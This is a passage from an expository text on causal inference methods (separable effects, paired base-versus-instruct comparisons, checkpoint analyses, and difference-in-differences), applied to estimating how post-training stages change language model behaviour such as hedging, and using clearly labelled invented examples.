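The illness that led to the operation causes a similar problem. Appendicitis or gallbladder inflammation always accompanied surgery in these data, so it forms a third component, and adjusting for it would have brought back the positivity violation. Pitts and colleagues had to assume that it had no effect of its own. They also analysed the two operations separately and found relative risks from anaesthesia of 1.10 for appendix surgery and 1.15 for gallbladder surgery. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both illnesses involve inflammation, which could have biased both estimates in the same way.

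The same data can't show the effect of surgery without anaesthesia, because several of the mediators, such as a reopened surgical wound, occur only after an operation. The formula would combine the complications of mothers who had surgery with the diagnosis rates of unexposed mothers who had the same complications, but no unexposed mother could have a reopened surgical wound. Estimating the effect of anaesthesia without surgery avoids this problem because the formula combines the mediator values of unexposed mothers with the diagnosis rates of exposed mothers, many of whom had no complications.

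Pitts and colleagues had little interest in surgery without anaesthesia, since withholding anaesthetics would itself do harm. But they showed why the joint effect of surgery and anaesthesia is a poor substitute for the effect of one component. In their simulated data, anaesthesia raised the risk by 28 percent, while surgery and anaesthesia together lowered it by 8 percent. A researcher who attributed the joint effect to anaesthesia would have wrongly concluded that anaesthesia lowered the risk.

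### Separating hedging training from instruction tuning

The following transfer to language models is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to know how often its assistant would hedge without the hedging training but with the rest of post-training unchanged. The treated unit (A = 1) is the finished assistant and the untreated one (A = 0) is its base model. O is the hedging training. N is instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers, and for this example it also includes everything else in post-training. M is whether a response has the style of an assistant's answer, as opposed to continuing the user's text. Y is whether the response hedges. The developer sends the same prompts to both models and gets these results:

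| Model | Share of responses in assistant style | Hedging rate in assistant style | Hedging rate in other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished assistant | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The observed hedging rates are:

Finished assistant: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48

Base model: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06

For instruction tuning without hedging training, the formula combines the assistant's styles with the base model's hedging rates:

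E[Y(1, 0)] = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.095

Under the assumptions, the developer's assistant would hedge in 9.5 percent of its responses without the hedging training, so the training added 38.5 percentage points.

The formula also gives the rate for hedging training without instruction tuning, which is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.34. Hedging training therefore adds 28 points to a base model and 38.5 points to a model with instruction tuning, because it has a larger effect on assistant-style responses. These are 67 percent and 92 percent of the total 42-point increase. The developer should use the 38.5-point figure, because it wants to know what would happen if it removed hedging training and kept the rest of the bundle.

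Instruction tuning without hedging training corresponds to surgery without anaesthesia, the combination that Pitts and colleagues could not identify. The calculation works here only because the base model writes in assistant style 20 percent of the time. If the developer had chosen a mediator that base models never produce, such as a special marker at the end of each answer, it would have had no base-model responses with that feature in which to measure a hedging rate.

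The result also depends on instruction tuning having no direct effect on hedging. If the example answers used in instruction tuning contained many disclaimers and this doubled the hedging rate in every style, the rate without hedging training would be 0.19 instead of 0.095, and the effect of hedging training would fall from 38.5 to 29 points. The effect would disappear if instruction tuning directly multiplied hedging by about five (0.48 divided by 0.095). That factor is much larger than the 1.13 that would erase the anaesthesia result, but instruction tuning changes a model's behaviour drastically and could raise a rate from 10 to 50 percent.

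### Holding the style fixed instead

The developer could also compare the two models with response style held fixed. This gives a controlled direct effect, the effect of the bundle when every unit has the same mediator value. It is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 for assistant-style responses and 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for the others. In this example, the separable effect of 0.385 is the average of these two effects, weighted by how often an instruction-tuned model uses each style.

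Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, warn that controlled and separable effects can differ in size and even in sign. They discuss a trial of oestrogen for prostate cancer in which some men died of cardiovascular disease before the cancer could kill them. Standard analyses treat these men as if they had dropped out of the study, which at best estimates the effect of oestrogen in a world where nobody dies of cardiovascular disease. A separable effect is instead the effect of a modified drug that acts on the cancer while its influence on cardiovascular death stays fixed.

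An invented example shows how the sign of the average effect can change. Half of the men are robust, and 95 percent of them avoid cardiovascular death. The other half are frail, and 30 percent of them do. Among men who avoid cardiovascular death, the treatment raises the risk of cancer death by 4 points in the robust group and lowers it by 6 points in the frail group. If nobody could die of cardiovascular disease, the average effect on the risk of cancer death would be (4 − 6) / 2 = −1 point. If cardiovascular deaths occur at the usual rates, the effect is (4 × 0.95 − 6 × 0.30) / 2 = +1 point.

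Kawahara and colleagues call this discrepancy "estimand error", to distinguish it from bias due to failed assumptions and from statistical error. Collecting more data does not reduce it. For the hedging question, a developer would be off by 1.5 points if it reported the controlled effect in assistant-style responses, and by 13.5 points if it reported the controlled effect in the other styles.

Controlled effects are unappealing in medicine because they involve an impossible world, such as one without cardiovascular death. This is less of a problem with models, because a developer can force a style, for example by writing the first few words of each response. The developer could even run the finished assistant on a prompt and then make the base model answer the same prompt in the style the assistant used. Robins and colleagues accept that cross-world quantities are observable in the rare cases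 where the same unit can receive both treatments in turn, and a prompt sent to two models seems to be such a case.

This removes the obstacle to measuring a natural effect, but it doesn't separate the components. The experiment would still compare a model with the whole bundle to a model with none of it, so the result would include any direct effect of instruction tuning on hedging. A forced style may also differ from one the model adopts unprompted, in which case the experiment would violate consistency.

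### Do the assumptions hold for a language model?

Developers have one clear advantage over doctors. They know exactly which datasets and rewards made up the bundle, and they can imagine removing any of them, whereas a doctor who wants to separate a drug's effects may have to imagine a new drug. The difficulty is finding suitable mediators.

**Instruction tuning may affect hedging directly.** Both components change the same weights, and the weights that determine a response's style also help determine what it claims and how confidently. Instruction tuning could teach a model to recognise questions it can't answer, or to copy the cautious tone of its examples, and neither would show up in a yes-or-no measure of style. The developer could record more mediators, such as length, tone and the number of factual claims. Pitts and colleagues point out that a longer list of mediators is more likely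 to account for the whole effect of N but also more likely to include something that O affects.

**Hedging training may affect style.** A reward for caution might teach a model to open with a disclaimer or to address the user more formally. In the example, this barely affects the main estimate. The base model hedges in 10 percent of assistant-style responses and 5 percent of others, so the hedging rate must lie between 5 and 10 percent whatever mix of styles instruction tuning alone would produce. The estimate for hedging training alone is much more sensitive to the mix of styles, since its possible range is 30 to 50 percent.

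**Prompts may influence both style and hedging.** Suppose half the prompts are medical, and the base model hedges in 12 percent of its answers to medical prompts and in none of its other answers, regardless of style. Suppose it also uses assistant style for a third of medical prompts and a fifteenth of the others. These figures reproduce the base model's row in the table exactly, including the hedging rates of 0.10 and 0.05, even though style has no effect on hedging. Instruction tuning alone would leave the rate at 0.06, so the formula's 0.095 is too high.

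Within one model, the prompts that lead to assistant-style responses differ from those that don't. The developer can correct for this difference by including the prompt's topic in C and applying the formula within each topic. Sending identical prompts to both models does not correct for it, because that only makes the two models comparable with each other.

Some confounding may remain even for a single prompt. A model writes its response one piece at a time, so an early choice of words can shape both the style and the hedging that follow. Style measured over the whole response may also be partly a result of the hedging. In the Medicaid study, every mediator had occurred by the time of birth and so preceded the outcome. A developer could approximate this ordering by judging style from the opening words and counting hedges only in the rest of the response.

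**The method needs an untreated model.** Estimating separable effects doesn't require a model that had one component without the other, but it still requires a model that had neither. If the developer never saved the base model, the hedging rates of 0.10 and 0.05 aren't available to combine with the assistant's styles. An outside researcher faces the same problem with any assistant whose base model is unavailable. And if the base model's pretraining text already included assistant conversations, it may not count as untreated.

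### When training changes a third trait

The assumptions so far amount to what Stensrud and colleagues call full isolation, in which each component acts only along its own route. They argue that this is often unrealistic, citing intensive blood pressure treatment. The treatment may injure the kidneys, but it may also prevent deaths, and patients who survive longer have more time to develop kidney injury. One component binds to receptors in the kidneys, and the other includes everything else. The treatment changes blood pressure, which affects both kidney injury and survival.

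Isolation is partial if only the second component changes blood pressure. Researchers can still identify the effects of both components if they record blood pressure over time. However, only the kidney component's effect is simple to interpret, as an effect that bypasses survival. The second component's effect combines its influence through survival with its influence through blood pressure.

If both components change blood pressure directly, the trial can't separate their effects. Robins and colleagues prove more generally that, when every relevant variable is recorded, the separate effects are identifiable from data on the bundle if and only if no variable responds directly to both components.

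For language models, the length of the response could play the role of blood pressure, since longer responses have more room for both assistant-style structure and hedging. With L for length, the formula for instruction tuning without hedging training has two possible forms:

If only instruction tuning changes length: Σ E[Y | m, l, A = 0] × P(m | l, A = 1) × P(l | A = 1)

If only hedging training changes length: Σ E[Y | m, l, A = 0] × P(m | l, A = 1) × P(l | A = 0)

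The first formula uses the finished assistant's distribution of lengths and the second uses the base model's. They generally give different answers, and responses from the two existing models can't show which is right. If both components change length, neither formula applies. This is the most plausible case, because instruction tuning teaches a model how long an answer should be and hedging adds words.

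### The four-arm experiment

A developer could test all of this by training four models from the same base: one with neither component, one with each component alone, and one with both. Stensrud and colleagues note that such a trial, with no loss of participants, identifies the separable effects whether or not the components act along separate routes. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for treatments that patients take over a long period, provided they also adhere perfectly.

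If the assumptions in the hedging example were correct, the four models would produce these results:

| Training | Share in assistant style | Hedging in assistant style | Hedging in other styles | Overall hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Instruction tuning only | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Hedging training only | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

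The developer should compare every column, because two errors could cancel out in the overall rate. If the model with only instruction tuning used assistant style in 70 percent of its responses instead of 90 percent, hedging training must affect style. If that model hedged in 20 percent of its assistant-style responses instead of 10 percent, instruction tuning might affect hedging directly, or style and hedging might share an unmeasured cause. Robins and colleagues caution that such an experiment can't always distinguish a missing causal route from an unmeasured common cause.

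The model with both components should also behave like the finished assistant. The two might differ if post-training included something the developer assigned to neither component, such as a separate stage of refusal training. Robins and colleagues describe a six-arm design to check for this, which adds one arm with the original bundle and one without it to the four combinations of components.

The arm with hedging training alone may be hard to interpret. A base model often doesn't answer the question, so a reward for cautious answers would have little to act on, and the developer might have to change the training to make it work. But the developer can check the estimate of 0.095 without this arm. They only need to see whether the model with instruction tuning alone matches the finished assistant in style, and whether it hedges as often as the base model within each style.

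Bundles with more components need larger experiments. If a bundle consists of a hedging reward, refusal data and a longer reinforcement learning stage, and each can be included or left out, there are eight combinations. Each combination should have several runs with different random seeds, and three runs each would mean training 24 models.

A developer that can afford to train its frontier model with instruction tuning alone can measure that model's hedging rate directly and doesn't need the formula. The four-arm experiment is more useful on a smaller model. If the smaller model doesn't show the table's pattern, the developer has good reason to distrust the formula for the frontier assistant. If it does, the developer must still assume that the two components act through the same routes in a much larger model.

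## Do base models and earlier checkpoints count as untreated?

A base model is the closest thing to an untreated assistant that most researchers can get. In the paired design, they send the same prompts to a base model and to the assistant its developer built from it, and treat the difference in behaviour as the effect of post-training. They can also compare successive checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, and attribute each change in behaviour to the training done between them.

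Comparing a model with its own base model or an earlier checkpoint avoids much of the confounding that affects comparisons between different developers' models. The two models have the same architecture, size and pretraining data because one was trained from the other, so they don't need to be matched on recorded traits. It is harder to determine what the difference between them measures and whether the earlier model is really untreated.

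### What the difference measures

Suppose a developer applies supervised fine-tuning (S) and then preference optimisation (P), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the better one. Let Y be the hedging rate after the listed stages, in that order:

Y(S, P) − Y(none) = [Y(S) − Y(none)] + [Y(S, P) − Y(S)]

The two stage effects always add up to the total, but the second is the effect of preference optimisation on a model that has already had this fine-tuning. It doesn't measure what preference optimisation would do to the base model, or what would happen if the developer reversed the stages. Each difference also includes the effects of everything the developer did in that stage, so separating one dataset or reward from the rest still requires the methods for bundles.

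Later training stages can also change an intervention's effect. If the developer put hedging examples into the fine-tuning data, Y(S) − Y(none) includes their effect at the end of fine-tuning, but preference optimisation may since have strengthened or removed the hedging. The untreated model would have been fine-tuned without those examples and then gone through preference optimisation, and no checkpoint from the actual run has that history. A saved checkpoint is exactly the untreated model only when the intervention is the whole of the last stage.

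### Opinions across training stages

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used checkpoints to find out when a model's expressed opinions change. They post-trained Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion. At each checkpoint they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five responses to each question. GPT-4o rated every response as supportive, neutral or opposed. For each training stage, the researchers measured how far the average probability of each stance moved, and what fraction of the steps it took to get close to its highest or lowest point.

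Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning data and settings, apart from chance variation between runs.

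Preference optimisation on a popular dataset had smaller effects. Across abortion, immigration and climate change, the largest shift was 0.13 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the answer pairs without a separate reward model. It was 0.20 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, and 0.27 with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal to no drift, which is hard to reconcile with a 27-point rise in support on climate change.

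They suspected that preferred and rejected answers in such datasets rarely differ in stance. To test this, they generated supporting and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and labelled the supporting ones as preferred. DPO then raised support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged. A small effect in the preference stage may therefore come from the dataset or the algorithm, and is not evidence that preference optimisation generally leaves opinions unchanged.

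*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) also found the largest changes during fine-tuning, in older models. It measured Llama-7B and three Pythia models before fine-tuning, after it, and after either PPO or DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, mostly during fine-tuning. Toxicity rose slightly after fine-tuning and fell after PPO or DPO, ending almost where it started. These changes were within the margin of error, but two large effects could cancel out in the same way. A researcher with only the base model and the finished assistant would miss both.

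### The effect of a stage depends on what came before

The fine-tuned model already often expressed support for immigration, and DPO strongly reinforced that stance. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels so that opposing answers were preferred, the model shifted only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. The effect of DPO thus depended on the opinions the model expressed after fine-tuning.

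There is a mathematical reason to expect this in reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of the stage. The best policy under this penalty is:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with equal rewards have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model.

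For example, suppose a fine-tuned model gives correct answers with hedging 60 percent of the time, correct answers without hedging 20 percent of the time, and wrong answers without hedging the other 20 percent. If the developer rewards only correctness and the wrong answers disappear, the hedged share rises from 60 to 75 percent, even though the reward doesn't depend on hedging. If fine-tuning had instead produced 20 percent hedged and 60 percent unhedged correct answers, the same reward would raise the hedged share only from 20 to 25 percent.

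In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on small networks trained on artificial sequences. With a penalty of the usual strength, the networks closely reproduced the reference model's preferences among equally rewarded answers. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning typically settled on a single answer in each group. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so running it last could overwrite the preferences that reinforcement learning had preserved. Bhatia and colleagues always fine-tuned first, as did Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, so their results don't show what the reverse order would do.

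### Comparing the models' internals

Researchers also use the paired design to test whether post-training removes something from a model or only changes how the model uses it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", to Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. The base model continued this one as an argument for abortion rights, while the Instruct version called the topic complex and listed arguments on both sides. Meta had post-trained the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (which keeps the best of several sampled answers) and DPO. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these methods, none of which is reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

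Tam had previously found a direction in the Instruct model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The prompts' scores along this direction spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the Instruct model. Tam then added vectors associated with partisan rhetoric to both models' activations. The base model produced partisan text, but the Instruct model still produced balanced text. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

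The steering result is better evidence for this than the narrower range is. Tam fitted the direction on the Instruct model, so we don't know whether the base model's scores along it measure partisanship. A narrower range also doesn't show that information was lost, because a network can shrink a signal in one layer and enlarge it in the next. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' small transformers, the share of activation variance that carried information the reward ignored fell by up to a factor of a thousand. But without heavy weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights, the part of that information that helped predict the next token stayed over 90 percent as recoverable as before.

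The change in the output may also have little to do with politics. A base model continues a text in the voice of its likely author. Given a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, this one wrote as the Foundation. Training on any set of questions and answers could teach a model to write as an outside commentator instead.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that post-training preserved some mechanisms and changed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base and Instruct models stored facts in closely matching places, with correlations of at least 0.98 on seven datasets. A classifier trained on the base model's activations recognised true statements from the Instruct model's activations about as well as one trained on the Instruct model.

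For refusal, by contrast, removing the Instruct model's own direction from its activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95 percent. Du and colleagues also examined a model from the Tülu 3 project that had only supervised fine-tuning. It shares Meta's base model but isn't a checkpoint on the way to Meta's Instruct model, so differences between it and the Instruct model can't be read as the effect of the stages after supervised fine-tuning.

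### Answers lost and gained

Average scores can hide most of what changed between two checkpoints. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares almost 30 pairs of models question by question on multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper calls it forgetting when a model answers a question correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, and backward transfer when the reverse is true.

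Lucky guesses produce both kinds of change even if the model's knowledge stays the same. If a and b are the accuracies before and after training and each question has k options, the expected share of questions that flip by chance in each direction is:

(1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

With four options and 60 percent accuracy both times, the share of answers expected to flip from right to wrong by chance is 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or 5.3 percent. Harmon and colleagues subtract this share from each count, assuming that the guesses before and after are independent. But two checkpoints of one model may share habits, such as choosing the first option when unsure. Fewer answers would then flip by chance, and the correction would remove some real forgetting.

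After this correction, instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B lose 10.8 percent of answers and gain 11.4 percent. The net gain was only 0.6 points, although more than a fifth of the answers changed. In mathematics, the model lost 7.3 percent and gained 19.3 percent. In "culture", a category with one task on sports and one on film recommendations, it lost 25.3 percent and gained 3.9 percent.

Whether a base model or its assistant version performs better can also depend on the task, even within one model family. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice required arithmetic. A single benchmark therefore can't establish whether post-training improved a model in general.

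### Different prompts for different models

Base models often fail to answer a bare question, so researchers tend to prompt them differently. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" to the end of each question for base models only. Harmon and colleagues gave base models several worked examples and gave post-trained models an instruction, in a chat format where one was available. The measured difference between base and post-trained models then includes the effect of the prompt as well as that of training.

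Harmon and colleagues show that apparent forgetting can depend heavily on the prompt. They compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions that had further pretraining on code. Chat-style prompts produced what looked like heavy forgetting, and prompts with worked examples produced much less. The coding models often responded to chat-style prompts by writing code, which made their answers hard to extract.

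A similar problem may have inflated the 19.3 percent gain in mathematics. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, the prompts for the base models included examples without reasoning, while the prompts for the post-trained models included an instruction to think step by step. MMLU supplies seven of the nine tasks in the mathematics category, so part of the gain probably comes from reasoning before answering. Harmon and colleagues think that gains from instruction tuning largely reflect better use of existing knowledge.

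Giving both models the same prompt doesn't make their scores comparable, because a base model may answer fewer of the questions. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju asked every model directly, without examples, whether it agreed with a stereotype, and scored the share of responses that meant "yes". If a base model fails to answer half the questions and agrees in 70 percent of the answers it does give, it scores 0.35. An assistant that also agrees in 70 percent of its answers, but answers every question, scores 0.70 only because it answers more often.

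Some of the rise they found could come from models answering more questions. That can't explain their result on ethics, where they counted how often a model denied that an immoral act was wrong. Answering more questions would have raised that rate, but it fell from 56.8 percent to 38.3 percent after PPO and to 40.3 percent after DPO.

A researcher can measure the prompt's influence by testing both models with both kinds of prompt. In this invented example, the outcome is the hedging rate:

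| Model | Chat prompt | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 15% |
| Finished assistant | 30% | 22% |

Post-training adds 25 points with a chat prompt and 7 with examples. The usual comparison uses a chat prompt for the assistant and examples for the base model, which gives 30 − 15 = 15 points and matches neither effect. The 25-point figure is the effect in the format users see, but the researcher should also report how often the base model answered at all.

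Worked examples of truthful or safe answers can teach a base model to be truthful or safe, so Harmon and colleagues left two such benchmarks out of their comparisons with base models. They suggest testing examples that show the question-and-answer format but contain no knowledge.

### When the base model is already partly treated

The main objection to the paired design is that a base model may have learned assistant behaviour before post-training began. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, lists synthetic datasets and web pages among the usual pretraining data. Web pages can contain chat transcripts, and developers may add instructions and model-written answers during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on more selective data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively clean because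 researchers can't rule out that newer ones such as Llama and Mistral learned from other models' outputs. These are reasons to doubt that base models are untreated, but neither paper measures how much of this material a base model received or what effect it had.

A base model's behaviour only hints at whether it has already been treated. Du and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. It could have learned to refuse from assistant transcripts or from people refusing requests in ordinary text. In Harmon and colleagues' tests of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, instruction tuning changed 6.7 percent of answers from right to wrong and 8.2 percent from wrong to right. The small net gain could mean that the tuning data contained little useful to learn, or that the base model had already learned from similar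 data.

Earlier exposure to assistant text biases the estimate. Suppose a base model would hedge in 5 percent of answers if its pretraining data contained no assistant text, but the actual base model saw such text and hedges in 20 percent, and the finished assistant hedges in 30 percent.

Paired difference: 30 − 20 = 10 points

Effect of all assistant training, including the exposure in pretraining: 30 − 5 = 25 points

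The 10-point figure is what post-training added to this base model, but it underestimates the effect of assistant training wherever it occurred by 15 points. The estimate is biased towards zero whenever the pretraining text pushes a model in the same direction as post-training, but less far. This is probably usual, because transcripts of assistants show many of the habits that developers train for.

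The bias can also go the other way. If the pretraining data contained many answers from an older, very cautious assistant, the base model might hedge in 40 percent of answers. The paired difference would then be −10 points, even though assistant training as a whole had raised hedging by 25 points.

A developer might instead ask what its post-training would have done to a clean base model. If the clean model would also have reached 30 percent, the effect would be 25 points. But exposure could make post-training more effective by familiarising the model with the format of a conversation. If the clean model would have reached only 12 percent, the effect would be 7 points and the paired estimate of 10 would be too high. The developer can't tell these cases apart by comparing the two existing models, so it would have to filter the pretraining data and train again.

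### What open pipelines allow

Outside researchers can't compare many assistants with their base models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned models from several families, but not for Phi-4, because Microsoft withheld the base model over safety concerns. Other developers, including Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, have released base models without their full pretraining data, so researchers can make the comparison but can't check how much of the treatment was already in that data.

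Some projects, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, publish their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can search the data for instructions and chat transcripts and see when they entered training. If most entered during mid-training, a checkpoint from just before then is a cleaner control than the final base model. The difference between that checkpoint and the treated model would still include everything else the model learned during mid-training. To remove this, researchers could repeat mid-training from the same checkpoint without the instructions and transcripts.

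Researchers can also start several models from one checkpoint. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open model with a published dataset and two instruction-tuned versions, one tuned on human-written data and the other on templated data and instructions generated by ChatGPT. The version tuned on human data scores lower on some benchmarks. Both versions had the same pretraining, so assistant text in the pretraining data can't by itself create a difference between them, although it could make a difference larger or smaller. The comparison estimates the effect of choosing one dataset over the other, which is narrower than the effect of instruction tuning.

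With the data and code, researchers could also repeat a stage with new random seeds or reverse the order of two stages. The developer of a closed model has the data and code for it and could run these checks itself. Outside researchers can usually access only the released versions, all of which have been through post-training.

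## Can differences in dose and timing between models replace a control group?

Developers that use the same kind of training rarely start in the same year or use the same amount. When a government extends a policy to every region, but in stages or to different degrees, economists can use similar differences to estimate the policy's effect. The hedging examples below use invented figures to show how their methods would apply to language models.

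### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose developer A adds a hedging reward between its 2024 and 2025 assistants, and developer B does not:

| Developer | Hedging in 2024 | Hedging in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adds the reward in 2025) | 12% | 30% | +18 |
| B (never adds it) | 10% | 16% | +6 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts B's change from A's. It assumes that without the reward, hedging at A would have risen by 6 points, as it did at B. A's 2025 assistant would then have hedged in 18 percent of answers, so the reward added 12 points.

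This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the reward both rates would have changed by the same amount. The two developers can differ in level, perhaps because A's pretraining text is more cautious, as long as that difference stays constant. Shahn and Hatfield (2024), in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, describe the usual justification, which treats an untreated outcome as a sum:

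untreated outcome = effect of the period + effect of the unit's fixed traits + random error

Subtracting each developer's 2024 rate removes the effect of its fixed traits. Subtracting B's change from A's then removes the effect of anything that affected all developers equally between 2024 and 2025. The result still includes the effect of any change that affected only A, such as a new base model.

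Parallel trends can fail when earlier behaviour prompted the treatment. If A added the reward because its 2024 assistant hedged unusually little, its rate might have risen more than B's even without the reward. The estimate also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in absolute or relative terms. B's rate rose by 60 percent, and the same relative rise would have taken A to 19.2 percent instead of 18. Analysts often check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but Shahn and Hatfield note that recent theoretical and statistical work has undermined the usual tests. With one model family on each side, an analyst also can't tell how much of the 12 points is due to chance.

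### When developers adopt the training in different years

If every developer eventually adopts the reward, those that adopt late can serve as controls for those that adopt early. The next table gives hedging rates in percent for three other developers.

| Developer | Reward starts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 10 | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Q | 2024 | 8 | 10 | 21 | 25 |
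| R | 2025 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 30 |

In 2023, P's rate rose by 12 points while Q's and R's each rose by 2, so the reward added 10 points at P. By 2024, only R remained untreated. P's rate had risen by 16 points since 2022 and R's by 5, so the effect at P was 11 points. Q's rate rose by 11 points in 2024 and R's by 3, so the effect at Q was 8 points.

These estimates assume that R's earlier assistants did not already reflect its plan to add the reward. That assumption would fail if R had told its annotators to favour cautious answers a year before adding it. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) explains that including not-yet-treated units can make estimates more precise than using never-treated units alone, but requires this extra assumption. When every unit is eventually treated, an analyst has no never-treated units and must use not-yet-treated ones.

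No developer is untreated in 2025, so the method gives no estimate for that year, and it gives none for R in any year. According to *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023), most researchers in this position drop the periods after the last adoption. Dropping them is a serious limitation for language models, because the remaining estimates describe assistants that the developers have since replaced.

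### Treated models as the comparison

Using P as the control for R in 2025 gives an effect of 10 points, because R's rate rose by 13 points and P's by 3. That estimate would be wrong if the reward's effect at P also changed that year, because P's rise would include the change. This happened in 2024, when P's rate rose by 4 points, 3 from the general trend and 1 because the reward's effect grew. Using P as the control that year would have given an estimate of 7 points for Q instead of 8.

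*Difference-in-Differences with Unequal Baseline Treatment Status* (Tazhitdinova and Vazquez-Bare) shows that this kind of comparison does not recover the average effect on the treated units unless the effect is immediate and constant. Many published regressions make such comparisons automatically, because they include an indicator for each group and each period and use all the variation. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille, 2022) reports that 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019 estimate regressions of this form.

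The comparison between R and P makes more sense under what Shahn and Hatfield call "treated" parallel trends. Here, that means assuming that R's rate would have risen by 3 points, as P's did, if R had used the reward in both years. R's 2024 assistant would then have hedged in 27 percent of answers if trained with the reward. It actually hedged in 17 percent, so the reward would have raised its rate by 10 points. This calculation also assumes that using the reward in 2024 would not have affected the 2025 assistant. That is plausible if R starts each version from a new base model, but less so if it trains new assistants on the old ones' answers.

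Once no more developers are adopting the reward, new evidence can come from one that drops it. Suppose P drops the reward in 2026 and its rate falls from 29 to 17 percent, while Q keeps the reward and its rate rises from 25 to 27 percent. If P's rate would also have risen by 2 points with the reward, it would have reached 31 percent, so the reward would have added 14 points. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) uses this kind of comparison, which requires a group that stays treated whenever another leaves treatment. The comparison is useful because it concerns a current model, but it requires P to have also removed the reward's traces, including hedged answers from older assistants in its training data.

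If all developers adopt the reward in the same year, we can estimate only how much its effects differ between models. Shahn and Hatfield illustrate this with a study by Kim and colleagues of childhood vaccination before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, in countries with high and low health coverage. The pandemic reached both groups, so the gap of 1.14 percent between their changes can show that it reduced vaccination less where coverage was high, but not how much it reduced vaccination in either group. Similarly, if hedging rises by 20 points in large models and 12 in small ones, the effects differ by 8 points under parallel trends, but they could be 20 and 12, or 10 and 2.

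### What a dose of zero would have done

Differences in dose seem to offer a way around this, since an analyst can plot the outcome against the dose and extend the line back to zero. Economists call it a heterogeneous adoption design when every unit starts untreated and then receives some positive dose, with the amount varying between units. Parallel trends now means that units with high and low doses would have changed equally, on average, if none had been treated. It follows that:

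average change at dose D = trend + D × average effect per unit of dose, among units with dose D

The analyst observes the left-hand side but neither the trend nor the effect. Suppose three developers fine-tune their models on 1, 2 and 4 batches of examples, and the models' scores on some test rise by 5, 7 and 11 points. Two equations fit these results perfectly:

Straight line: change = 3 + 2D

Curve through the origin: change = 7.25D − 2.625D² + 0.375D³

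| Dose | Observed change | Effect if the line is right | Effect if the curve is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

If the straight line is correct, scores would have risen by 3 points without the treatment, so the effect at dose 4 is 8 points. If the curve is correct, scores would not have risen without the treatment, so the effect is 11 points. Other curves fit equally well, each with its own trend, and the effect at dose 4 is always 11 points minus that trend. A thousand more models with doses of 1, 2 and 4 would not show which equation is correct, because the equations' predictions differ only at other doses.

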